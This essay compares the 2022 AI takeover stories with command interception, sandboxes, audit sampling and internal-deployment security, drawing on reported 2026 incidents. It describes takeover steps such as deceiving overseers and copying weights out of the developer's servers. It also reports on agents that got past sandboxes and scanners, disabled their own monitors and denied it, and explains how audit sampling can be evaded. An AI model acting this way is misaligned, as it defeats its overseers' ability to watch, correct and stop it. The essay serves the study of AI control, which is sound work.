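# Control Defenses Against the Steps of the 2022 AI Takeover Stories

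## The 2022 takeover stories and the steps they describe

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain power over people that people cannot take back. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the idea widely known, and described a machine far more intelligent than any human. In 2022, several writers started instead from the methods companies were already using to train AI models. They described how a model trained this way might come to deceive the people in charge of it, act together with many copies of itself, break into the servers that run it and secure copies that nobody can shut down.

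Developers have since had to think about defenses against misbehaving agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can issue commands and act on their results. Four defenses matter here. Command interception checks an agent's action before it takes effect and can block it or pass it to a person. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. Audit sampling reviews a share of agents' past actions to find misconduct. Internal-deployment security consists of the permissions, network limits and records that govern what AI systems can do inside the company that built them.

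These four defenses might stop or slow some steps in the stories, reveal others only afterwards, and miss others. In 2022, people could only guess which steps would be which. In 2026, leading developers disclosed that their own agents had reached real systems without permission, so the stories can now be compared with real incidents.

### Cotra's story of Magma and Alex

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (July 2022) is the most detailed of the stories. It describes a fictional company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do a research scientist's work through an ordinary computer. Alex receives an image of the screen and produces keystrokes, which let it look things up, write software, send messages and train other models. Magma uses a training method that Cotra calls human feedback on diverse tasks.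 Alex first learns to predict text, video and other data, then to imitate what people do at a computer. It is then trained by reinforcement learning, attempting tasks that range from mathematics puzzles and games to programming and business advice, and receiving a numerical reward for how well it does. Some rewards come from automatic measures such as a game score, and many come from human evaluators who judge the result. Cotra chose this method because it contained nothing fundamentally new. She thought that a team with enough computing power, and enough money for evaluators, could start work on such a model right away.

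The plot has a lab phase and a deployment phase. In the lab, Alex works on Magma's own servers with downloaded copies of parts of the internet, and engineers can easily shut it down or go back to an older version. There it comes to understand that it is a machine-learning model, how its training works and how the people who score it think. Cotra calls this situational awareness. She doesn't expect it to take a flash of insight, because the evidence appears throughout the training material and a company that wants a model to do machine-learning research has to teach it most of this anyway. Alex then comes to play the training game, Cotra's term for doing what evaluators reward, including by deceiving them, rather than what they intend.

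The argument depends mostly on that last move. Evaluators sometimes hold false beliefs, and Alex gets less reward for an honest answer that contradicts one. In Cotra's example, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s, and Alex works out that the Earth goes round the Sun. If training contains even a few such cases, a model that always tells the truth scores below one that tells the truth except when a lie would get more reward. Removing every such case would only make their scores equal. In her appendices, Cotra considers the obvious fixes, including better-informed evaluators, more varied tasks, requiring Alex to justify its actions, and staged temptations with a penalty for giving in. She argues that each fix changes which behavior gets the most reward, but Alex still looks for that behavior. For example, a more expert panel would still have blind spots, and Alex would learn them.

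Some colleagues had suggested to Cotra that honesty could be easier for a network to learn than deceit. She was not convinced, because training would then have to be strong enough to produce a model that can do a scientist's work, yet too weak to find a strategy that reliably earns more reward. She acknowledged that her argument was based on incentives, with little observation behind it. She thought the models of 2022 lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game, so experiments on them could not have changed her mind much either way.

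In the lab, Alex's flattery does little harm, much like that of students who flatter teachers or consultants who flatter clients. The stakes rise when Magma, satisfied with Alex's test results, runs hundreds of thousands or millions of copies, connects them to the internet and has them improve chips, robots and AI software. Better hardware and higher profits let Magma run more copies, and the copies research how to make themselves more capable. Magma's researchers can no longer follow what is happening. Cotra compares them to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They keep giving rewards, but base them on crude signs such as whether profits are rising.

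Eventually Alex can expect more reward from a takeover than from continued service. The form of the takeover depends on what training has made Alex pursue. If Alex wants a high number in Magma's records, its copies could seize the datacenter by force, edit the number and hold the building. If it wants a person to enter a high score, they could take that person hostage. If it wants people to believe its work is good, they could show the staff impressive logs and bug reports that have nothing to do with what is happening on the machines. If training has left Alex with a mix of other goals, Cotra expects that freedom from human control would serve most of those too. She thinks that if Magma caught and punished a premature attempt, Alex would learn to wait for a better opportunity. She explains Alex's motives in detail but says little about how the seizure would happen, which makes it hard to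 test a particular defense against the story.

### What Cotra assumed, and what she left out

Cotra concludes that takeover is more likely than not, but only under three assumptions, which she states at the outset. The first is "racing forward", in which AI companies train the most powerful models they can and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity. The second is that training larger models on harder tasks, with no change of strategy, is enough to produce a system that can advance frontier science by itself. The third is a "naive safety effort", in which companies work hard to make their models behave well in everyday situations but take only the most basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

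Cotra found the second assumption plausible enough to be worth exploring. She adopted the first and third without claiming to believe them. In her experience, conversations about takeover kept turning into arguments over whether people would heed warning signs or build such systems at all, and she wanted to establish first what would happen if nobody took special measures to prevent it. She thought slower progress was more likely than this scenario, with more specialized models and no real line between training a system and using it. Still, she saw a greater than 5% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that sets off an explosion in scientific and technological progress, would arrive within ten years.

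The third assumption matters most here because it leaves out the defenses. Cotra lists measures that would go beyond her baseline, including better computer security in AI labs, which would make it harder for a model to tamper with its own rewards, and having several models check one another during deployment. These measures are closely related to internal-deployment security and oversight by a second model, and Magma has neither. The story describes what Cotra expected without such defenses, so Alex's success is not a forecast that command interception or a well-built sandbox would fail. But she also warns that if companies do race, the least cautious among them may make the third assumption true in practice.

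### Karnofsky's "AI headquarters"

Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's manager at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) a month before her story. He leaves motive aside and considers whether AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if they coordinated against it. Unlike Bostrom's scenario, which depended on abilities far beyond the human, Karnofsky's depends on numbers. He estimates that the first developer of such a system could run several hundred million copies of it. His appendix tries to answer the objection that people can always unplug the servers.

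In the main version, people themselves put AI systems to use throughout the economy because it is profitable. The systems mostly behave while they wait for a chance to act together. People catch a few of them stealing or lying but keep using AI. The systems still need a property safe from shutdown where they can run servers, do research and build equipment, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". They might recruit human allies, through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment later, and have those allies rent the servers and buy the land. On paper, the headquarters would be an ordinary human business. Or they might find security holes in the servers of the company that runs them and set up what he calls "fakery", in which every system would appear to the staff to be working on the company's projects while the systems actually used the server farm as their headquarters.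 A headquarters can then grow, split across several sites and become dangerous enough that governments hesitate to attack it.

A shorter second version is set in a world that has been careful and runs few AI systems. Idle computing power lies around like "dry tinder", an image Karnofsky takes from the researcher Carl Shulman. A single system could hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, find some human allies and grow from there.

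Karnofsky calls all of this speculative and offers the routes as examples. He is confident in the general claim that a population of that size would find some way. For the break-ins, he relies mostly on an impression, which he thought uncontroversial, that security holes are common and that reasonably competent people can find many of them. That is fair for software in general, but it is not an estimate of how well a company's servers would hold up once the company treats its own models as possible intruders.

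Karnofsky later took up motive in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, with an argument much like Cotra's. In training, an AI that tries to please the judge does as well as an honest one wherever the judge is right, and better wherever the judge is wrong. He also explains that a machine can aim at something without desiring it, as the chess computer Deep Blue aimed at checkmate by calculating which moves led there and choosing them. Like Cotra, he assumes for the sake of analysis that developers take no specific countermeasures. By the end of August, in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) had started from Cotra's argument and asked what strategies would be available to a developer.

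### Branwen's escaping model

The earliest of the three, Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (March 2022), is an openly fictional short story with many links to research papers. It describes how quickly things might go wrong with only the kinds of neural network and scaling effects that researchers already knew about. A researcher at an invented company, MoogleBook, starts an experiment because a reviewer has asked for better statistics, then goes out to the bars. The run is just small enough to escape the reporting rules of an international agreement. His program, HQU, trains on a huge mixture of tasks, including using websites. MoogleBook's sandbox has live internet access because stale copies of websites make poor training material and nothing really bad has happened so far.

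During the night, HQU begins to include itself in its model of the world. It has read an old dialogue with an evil AI, "Clippy", that turns on its makers, and because it is a very good predictor of text, it begins to assign some probability to the hypothesis that it is Clippy. The reward it imagines for seizing control of its own computers is larger than any it encountered in training. It breaks into a badly built outside website and copies its weights there, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it. The transfer doesn't set off MoogleBook's alarms because 50 terabytes is a small amount by the company's standards. MoogleBook also has no auditor, who would have found it odd that the episode ended with a reward of zero after a run of near-perfect scores.

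A single copy is easy to destroy, so Clippy chooses speed over stealth. It steals cryptocurrency, rents computing power under false identities and takes over about a billion devices. It stirs up online quarrels to occupy the researchers who might expose it, and blackmails people with material from their own phones. One government model, built with great care and constantly audited, detects what is happening and advises its operators to push the emergency button. The managers who read the advice don't have the authority to push it. They order a second run to rule out a false alarm, and Clippy destroys the machine during that run. By the time people start to take parts of the internet offline, there are too many copies in too many places, and the end comes within a month.

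Branwen's story is weak as a forecast. HQU needs a stroke of luck that the story presents as improbable, and the human guards are asleep, absent or powerless. When Branwen first posted the story on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who had read many of the papers behind it could not figure out how HQU was supposed to work. The story is more useful as a list of failures. Unlike Cotra and Karnofsky, Branwen describes particular safeguards failing at particular moments: a sandbox with an opening, an alarm with the wrong threshold, a missing auditor, and a warning that reaches people who may not act on it.

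### The steps side by side

Five steps recur, though no story gives them equal weight.

| Step | Cotra | Karnofsky | Branwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving overseers | Central. Alex plays the training game in the lab; after deployment it may show staff invented records | Systems behave well while they wait; "fakery" hides what they do on company servers | Slight. Nobody is watching the run |
| Coordinating copies | Magma itself runs up to millions of copies, which act together | AI systems across the economy wait to act as one | Copies on about a billion devices share work and updates |
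| Breaking into servers | Seizure of the datacenter; tampering with records and scores appears in an appendix as more speculative | Security holes in the company's servers, or in outside servers in the "dry tinder" version | The escape itself, then mass hijacking of devices |
| Securing copies beyond shutdown | The copies hold Magma's datacenter against people | An "AI headquarters" on rented, bought or secretly used property | Weights copied out, then so many copies that none matters |
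| Gaining power through people | Manipulated evaluators, later hostages | Allies won by deception, threats or promises | Impersonation, blackmail, stirred-up quarrels |

The three stories differ on weight exfiltration, the copying of a model's weights to machines outside the developer's control. Branwen's story includes it. In Cotra's, the copies stay in Magma's datacenter. She says in a footnote that she left out escapes during training, though she considers them plausible and admits that the omission makes her story understate the risk. Karnofsky has an AI system copy itself onto hacked servers only in the "dry tinder" version of his story. In his main version, a headquarters on rented machines would also need the weights to run the same systems, but he never describes how they get there. He and Cotra both describe a rogue deployment on the developer's own computers, where copies of a model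 run without the developer's approval or monitoring. A defense that checks only for large outgoing transfers would miss such a deployment.

Magma gives Alex internet access, because an AI scientist that cannot act on the world would earn nothing. HQU's makers also give it access, with some filtering, and HQU breaks in only when it moves from the permitted website to the machine behind it. A sandbox therefore has a clear use in Branwen's story but hardly any in the second half of Cotra's, where the owner has granted access for business reasons. The stories also differ in pace. In Branwen's, people have days to react. In Cotra's, decades of innovation happen within months, and the overseers (the people or models that judge, score or approve an AI system's work) are hampered less by a lack of time than by no longer understanding what they are looking at.

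None of the steps is unique to these three writers. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021, updated May 2022), a long report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, uses premises and probabilities instead of a plot. Carlsmith argues that a system with long-term goals would have reason to behave well in tests and to persuade decision-makers to deploy it, and that a system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of hacked computers would be hard to eradicate. His list of early warning signs includes lying to people, breaking out of contained environments and getting unauthorized access to resources. Unlike the other writers, he thinks the separate misconduct of many uncoordinated systems could add up to a catastrophe. He assumes no sudden leap in ability. He is also more hopeful about correction. A lab that notices its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut it down, and he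 thinks such efforts "might well" be enough to avert the worst. He first put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in the 2022 update.

This agreement deserves less weight than it might seem to, because the writers drew on shared ideas and did not arrive at the steps independently. Cotra and Karnofsky were colleagues, and both thank Carl Shulman in their pieces, as Carlsmith does in his report.

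### Alex and present-day agents

The language-model agents of 2026 differ from Alex in ways that bear on defense. For concreteness, Cotra described Alex as a network that receives a screen image at each step, outputs a keystroke and stores its long-term memories as raw internal activity that no person could read. Present agents work largely in text. They write commands and often some of their reasoning, and an overseer can inspect these and the results their tools return in a transcript, though the written reasoning may be incomplete. Alex also comes from one giant training run and moves from the lab to the world in a single step. Developers now produce one model after another and use each inside the company, often before its public release (internal deployment), and some agents have reached outside systems while still being tested. In this respect, present practice is closer to what Cotra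 mainly expected than to the story she told, which she
simplified. Training has changed less, since it still combines prediction, imitation and reinforcement learning. Cotra also held that her argument didn't depend on a particular architecture, only on flexible inputs and outputs and a usable memory over long tasks. The largest difference is in ability. Alex can, by assumption, automate frontier science and, in sufficient numbers, defeat humanity, whereas present agents do a growing share of their developers' research while people still set its direction.

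## How the four defenses work and what each depends on

Magma trusted Alex's favorable test results. Command interception, sandboxes, audit sampling and internal-deployment security require less trust because they are meant to work even if the model is acting against the company that runs it. If training has failed to give the model good aims, these defenses limit what it can do or help people discover the failure.

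Such a defense should still work when the model is trying to defeat it. A machine with no network connection meets this test, at least until the model finds a connection that nobody knew about. A prompt that forbids using the internet works only if the model obeys. The developer doesn't have to know what the model wants, which helps if Cotra is right about the training game. A barrier built for a scheming model should also stop a careless one, and the agents in the 2026 incidents mostly pushed past limits to finish their assigned tasks.

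Developers do not rely on these defenses alone. The newsletter Transformer reported in September 2026 that the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the safety document published with the model, described the model's own alignment as "the main lever" for avoiding harm and the monitoring of its reasoning as an additional layer. OpenAI also conceded in the card that it would probably not notice if the model secretly held back on a test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, explains that the company depends most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as the model gains wider access. This is in tension with Cotra's story, in which wider access makes Alex dangerous.

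| Defense | What it covers | When it acts | What it can do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command interception | An agent's next action, sometimes with the run that led to it | Before the action takes effect | Prevent, or delay while a person decides | Every risky action goes through the check; the reviewer can judge it; a refusal is binding |
| Sandbox | Everything the agent might reach from its environment | All the time, with no judgment of the action | Prevent, or delay an agent that looks for a way out | No openings that the developer has overlooked |
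| Audit sampling | Records of a share of past actions | Afterwards | Detect | Complete and honest records; a random choice; a reviewer who recognizes misconduct |
| Internal-deployment security | Accounts, permissions, network connections and logs across the company | When an agent asks for access, and afterwards through the logs | Prevent, delay and detect | Narrow permissions; coverage of every job; logs the agent cannot change; someone with authority to stop a run |

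### Judging actions before they happen

The simplest form of command interception asks a person to approve each risky step. People soon tire of this and look for ways to avoid it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI dealt with this problem in Codex, its coding agent. By default, Codex could read files, edit within a designated area and run commands inside its sandbox, but many ordinary steps, such as a routine network call, needed the user's approval. Users who tired of approving them switched to a mode with no enforced limits. OpenAI therefore had a separate agent decide whether to approve such steps.

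Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing agent looked at the other 720, approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. People had to handle three requests instead of 720.

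Those numbers show that the system is tolerable to use, which matters because people switch off defenses they can't tolerate. They show less about how safe it is. About 93% of the actions never reached the reviewer, so their safety depended entirely on the sandbox. The refusal count also doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals a careful person would have refused. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer did well on OpenAI's tests of dangerous actions, which gave the company enough confidence to use it internally.

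Reviewing one action at a time has a further limit, which OpenAI encountered with a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes what happened when employees began to use the model. In an internal evaluation, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox blocked outside access, and after an hour the model found a way past the restriction and posted. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

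In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. An automatic scanner blocked its first attempt. The model then worked around the scanner and said so, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that every step in a run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

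OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also built a monitor that reads the whole run so far and can pause it and alert the user, then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases with these safeguards, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. One of the misses was an unjustified and unsuccessful attempt to get into other employees' computing environments.

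This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI gave no counts and already knew the cases, and a replayed run does not always repeat the original behavior. The user also makes the final decision after an alarm and can let the run continue. That makes sense when the user can recognize a false alarm, but Magma's staff could not have told whether an alarm was false.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), praised OpenAI for the pause and for its candor, and accepted monitoring as one layer among several. But he argued that monitoring won't keep working against a model that keeps trying to get around its limits, because the model will get better at evading them. He also argued that fixing each failure as it turns up leaves the underlying fault in place. The contest case somewhat supports his view, because a restriction that had been enough for earlier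 models failed against a more persistent one.

### Closing the environment

A sandbox can block an action even if nobody understands it. This is especially useful in a world like Cotra's, where overseers can no longer follow what the models are doing. If the agent's machine has no route to the internet, the agent can't get online, however good its argument for doing so.

The developer has to be right about the routes out of the sandbox, though. In the evaluations that led to Anthropic's incidents, the company's Claude models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), they had access from the start because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor the outside partner that built the tests knew about. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts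 on its public models, because Anthropic wanted to measure what they could do and had meant the closed environment to make that safe.

OpenAI now uses several barriers in its research systems. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and an outer perimeter cuts the cluster off from the internet. OpenAI considers it irresponsible to train frontier models with live internet access, given the present state of alignment, monitoring and internet security. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, to find weaknesses before a model does during training. This is probably the most realistic test available, but it relies on the models to report the openings they find. The defense should not assume they will, because a model working against the company could find an opening and not report it.

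A closed environment slows work and costs money. By August 2026 OpenAI had paused a significant number of training and evaluation jobs for Astra until it could move them to better-protected systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A developer can accept the delay and expense during training, but an agent that does an employee's work has to reach the employee's files and tools, and every permission it needs is a deliberate opening in the sandbox.

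A sandbox that eventually fails can still delay a model. The model in the contest case needed an hour, which leaves plenty of time to respond, but only if somebody is watching and has the power to intervene.

### Permissions, coverage and the power to stop

The damage an agent can do inside the company depends largely on ordinary matters such as which accounts it uses. An agent that works through an employee's account can reach whatever the employee can. *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026), an article by the Romanian news agency Mediafax that relays a Reuters investigation, reports that staff had repeatedly warned OpenAI's management and board that internal access was too broad. Much of the company's code sat in one shared store, where employees could read about projects unrelated to their own work. Agents made this more worrying because they can search large amounts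 of material quickly. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems and that the shared store does not contain its models' weights.

Narrow permissions prevent some misconduct. To notice the rest, the company must monitor every place where agents run, which OpenAI did not do before July 2026. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered its riskiest work. The agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that month did so during internal cybersecurity evaluations, where the misbehavior monitors were not running, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21. A day earlier, it had written in its post about the long-running model that nothing serious had happened since it restored access.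 Both statements can be true because they concern different parts of the company.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded behavior with its current monitors running. They alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that this is the company's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has appeared. A September incident is better evidence because it happened during a live run, when nobody knew in advance what the monitors had to find. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026).

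Coverage can also shrink because agents now write and change the software that monitoring depends on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two such cases, which Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* (2026) dates to October 3 and October 6. In one, a researcher had told an agent not to post on Slack while it gathered material there. The agent applied this instruction to safety alerts and suppressed them, so the monitor kept recording but its alerts reached no one. In the other, an agent that was moving a program to a new setup removed the program's monitor and denied it when the user asked. Neither case was rated severe enough to page the security team immediately, and no automatic system stopped either run.

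These were ordinary engineering tasks, and OpenAI admits that it has no satisfying explanation for the behavior. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI also admits that in several cases a monitored agent launched a new deployment that was not monitored. OpenAI has since given its reviewing agent specific instructions to block attempts to disable monitoring. The reviewer already had a more general instruction to block attempts to get around security measures, which evidently had not been enough.

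Finally, somebody has to be able to stop the run. Under a rule OpenAI described in August, the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams responsible should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The managers in Branwen's story waited when they were unsure whether their alarm was real, whereas OpenAI's rule calls for a pause if that doubt remains. According to Help Net Security, the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output.

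In November OpenAI added a central switch called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job receives an identifier. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After an order to stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the system refuses all requests. OpenAI put the check at the point where models produce output because researchers change their own code too often for a critical safety function to depend on it.

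The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor gives the order. Under the August rule, the alert and the decision could take up to an hour before that. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* (2026), the process behind a job may keep running after Control Room has cut off its access to the model. A program that an agent had already started could therefore keep running too. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the switch or how often the alarm was false. Control Room would not receive permission requests from a model running outside the system, and OpenAI continually checks for such models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* (2026).

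### The arithmetic of audit sampling

Audit sampling comes after all this, when the actions are over. Suppose that reviewers read a share *f* of all actions, chosen at random, and that they recognize a bad action with probability *r* when they read one. They catch any particular bad action with probability *fr* and miss it with probability 1 − *fr*. If an agent commits *n* bad actions, and the chances of catching them are independent, the reviewers miss all of them with probability (1 − *fr*)^*n*. The chance that they catch at least one is therefore

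1 − (1 − *fr*)^*n*

If reviewers check 1% of actions and recognize 80% of the bad ones they see, they have a 0.8% chance of catching any single bad action. Their chance of catching at least one is about 55% if there are 100 bad actions and about 98% if there are 500. On average, the first bad action they catch is the 125th.

Sampling is therefore a good way to detect repeated misbehavior. Reviewers will catch an agent that regularly cheats on its tasks or reads files it has no reason to open, and if each instance does little harm, missing more than a hundred of them hardly matters. A sample of this size is nearly useless against a single decisive act, such as successfully copying the weights. Reading everything would raise the chance of catching that act to 80%, but reviewers would still learn of it only after it had happened.

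The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Suppose the reviewer always recognizes misconduct except for one kind, which it never recognizes, and there is a 20% chance that the agent's misconduct is of that kind. The average recognition rate is still 80%. But in that 20% of cases, more bad actions don't make detection more likely, because the reviewer can't recognize any of them.

| Bad actions | 1% reviewed, independent chances | 5% reviewed, independent chances | 1% reviewed, shared blind spot |
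|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 55% | 98% | 51% |
| 500 | 98% | almost 100% | 79% |

Bad actions also tend to cluster. If reviewers pick whole transcripts, and all 500 bad actions are in one of them, a 1% sample has at most a 1% chance of including any. In that case, *n* in the formula is the number of transcripts containing bad actions, which is one. An agent might also evade review if it could predict which runs reviewers would read and misbehave only in the others, or if it could falsify its transcript to hide the misconduct.

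OpenAI's monitoring begins with detectors that use little compute and look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026), the system passes whatever these flag, plus a random 5% of the rest, to a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. OpenAI includes the random sample because it is still finding out whether the detectors respond to unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior. For frontier reinforcement learning and all internal use of Codex, the system skips the detectors and sends everything to the reading model. A company that uses models as reviewers can evidently review far more than 1% of the records. The audit is then limited by how complete the records are and whether the reviewer understands them.

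### Anthropic's search of its transcripts

Anthropic faced both problems in the summer of 2026. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its cybersecurity evaluations for runs in which Claude had reached the internet. It stopped all such evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic said it reviewed 141,006 runs. If reviewers had read only a random 1% of them, and recognized such a run 80% of the time, they would have had less than a 5% chance of finding any of the six.

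The search was fast but came late, since the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either. The office of US Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic wrote that monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner, and that both it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

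The search was also incomplete. Anthropic had left the scan to an AI agent because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while preparing files for METR, an independent AI evaluator that was going to investigate the incidents. They included a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. It had ended when the model used up its allowance of text, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* (2026) recounts. In the formula's terms, the share of those transcripts under review had been zero, so a more perceptive reviewer would not have helped.

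Anthropic then searched much more broadly, checking about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude read the 9.2 million (about 2%) that this search flagged and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or worse severity. The result is reassuring about agents that reach the internet, but much less so about misconduct that stays inside the company's systems, because Claude read only transcripts with signs of internet access.

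Finding a transcript is easier than judging it. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models had written in their reasoning that they believed they were in a simulation. After more work it withdrew that view. It now thinks the models were biased toward interpreting the evidence in a way that let them continue, and that it should not have drawn strong conclusions from what Claude said about its own beliefs.

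One of Anthropic's monitors made a similar mistake when Anthropic tested which of them would have caught the incidents. The new monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behavior reliably. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize a real system when Anthropic showed them the results of each step without that reasoning.

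This is in tension with what OpenAI learned from its long-running model. A reviewer who sees only one step may miss where the sequence is going, while one who reads everything may come to share the agent's view of it. Showing the reviewer all the actions and results but not the agent's explanations might help, but it would remove useful evidence in the many cases where a model's reasoning openly reveals what it is doing. Neither company has published a comparison that settles this.

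### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

If each defense rests on conditions that can fail unnoticed, a developer should show before a run begins that those conditions are met. Industries in which failures can kill people have long used safety cases for this purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI companies, which should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release.

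OpenAI proposed it for training on September 29, 2026, while its most capable models were on hold after that month's escape. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* (2026) sets out the proposal. Developers would have to stop rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, and track whether models recognize that they are in a test, with thresholds that block further progress. They would use versions of the model taken from the training run to attack their own sandboxes and every service the model could reach during training. They would store transcripts so that nobody can alter them. They would also run live monitoring tuned to miss as little as possible, with alerts that call a person on duty and automatically pause the run.

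Together, these steps would supply much of what the four defenses depend on, including honest records and a way to stop a run without waiting for a meeting. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. OpenAI also called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. When training resumed on October 1, with the models cut off from the internet, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practices. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Mowshowitz was unsure the proposal would be enough but thought full implementation would be far better than existing practice.

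OpenAI has since made parts of it binding on itself. By November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case before Control Room would let it run. After the October cases, OpenAI also planned to require a separate safety case for how each category of work is monitored, and to automatically shut down any work that fell short. A model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and from internal use to public release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may take part in these decisions, overseen by a board committee.

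The company still judges its own argument. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments are meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they would not get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

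## Coordinating many copies

### Why numbers matter

Karnofsky's argument depends on there being many copies, because one AI system with roughly human abilities could no more overpower humanity than one person could. In a footnote on his blog, Cold Takes, he estimates how many copies a developer could run, using figures adapted from Cotra's earlier report forecasting how much computing power human-level AI would need.

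Karnofsky assumes that training the first such system takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The operations that went into training would therefore be enough to run a single copy for

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to about 300 million years of work. The developer still has the computers used for training. If training took a year, those computers could run about 300 million copies at once for the next year. If it took three months, the computers must be four times as powerful and could run more than a billion copies at once.

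The number of copies depends on the ratio of the compute used in training to the compute needed to run each copy. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is only a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, which makes the number of copies ten times larger. But his training figure assumes that human-level AI arrives early, around 2036, and he says that Cotra's central assumptions would give a higher total. Even if his total is a hundred times too high, the developer could still run about three million copies, roughly the number of people who serve in the US armed forces and reserves. Karnofsky's total equals 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He expects the number of copies to grow, because they could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they have.

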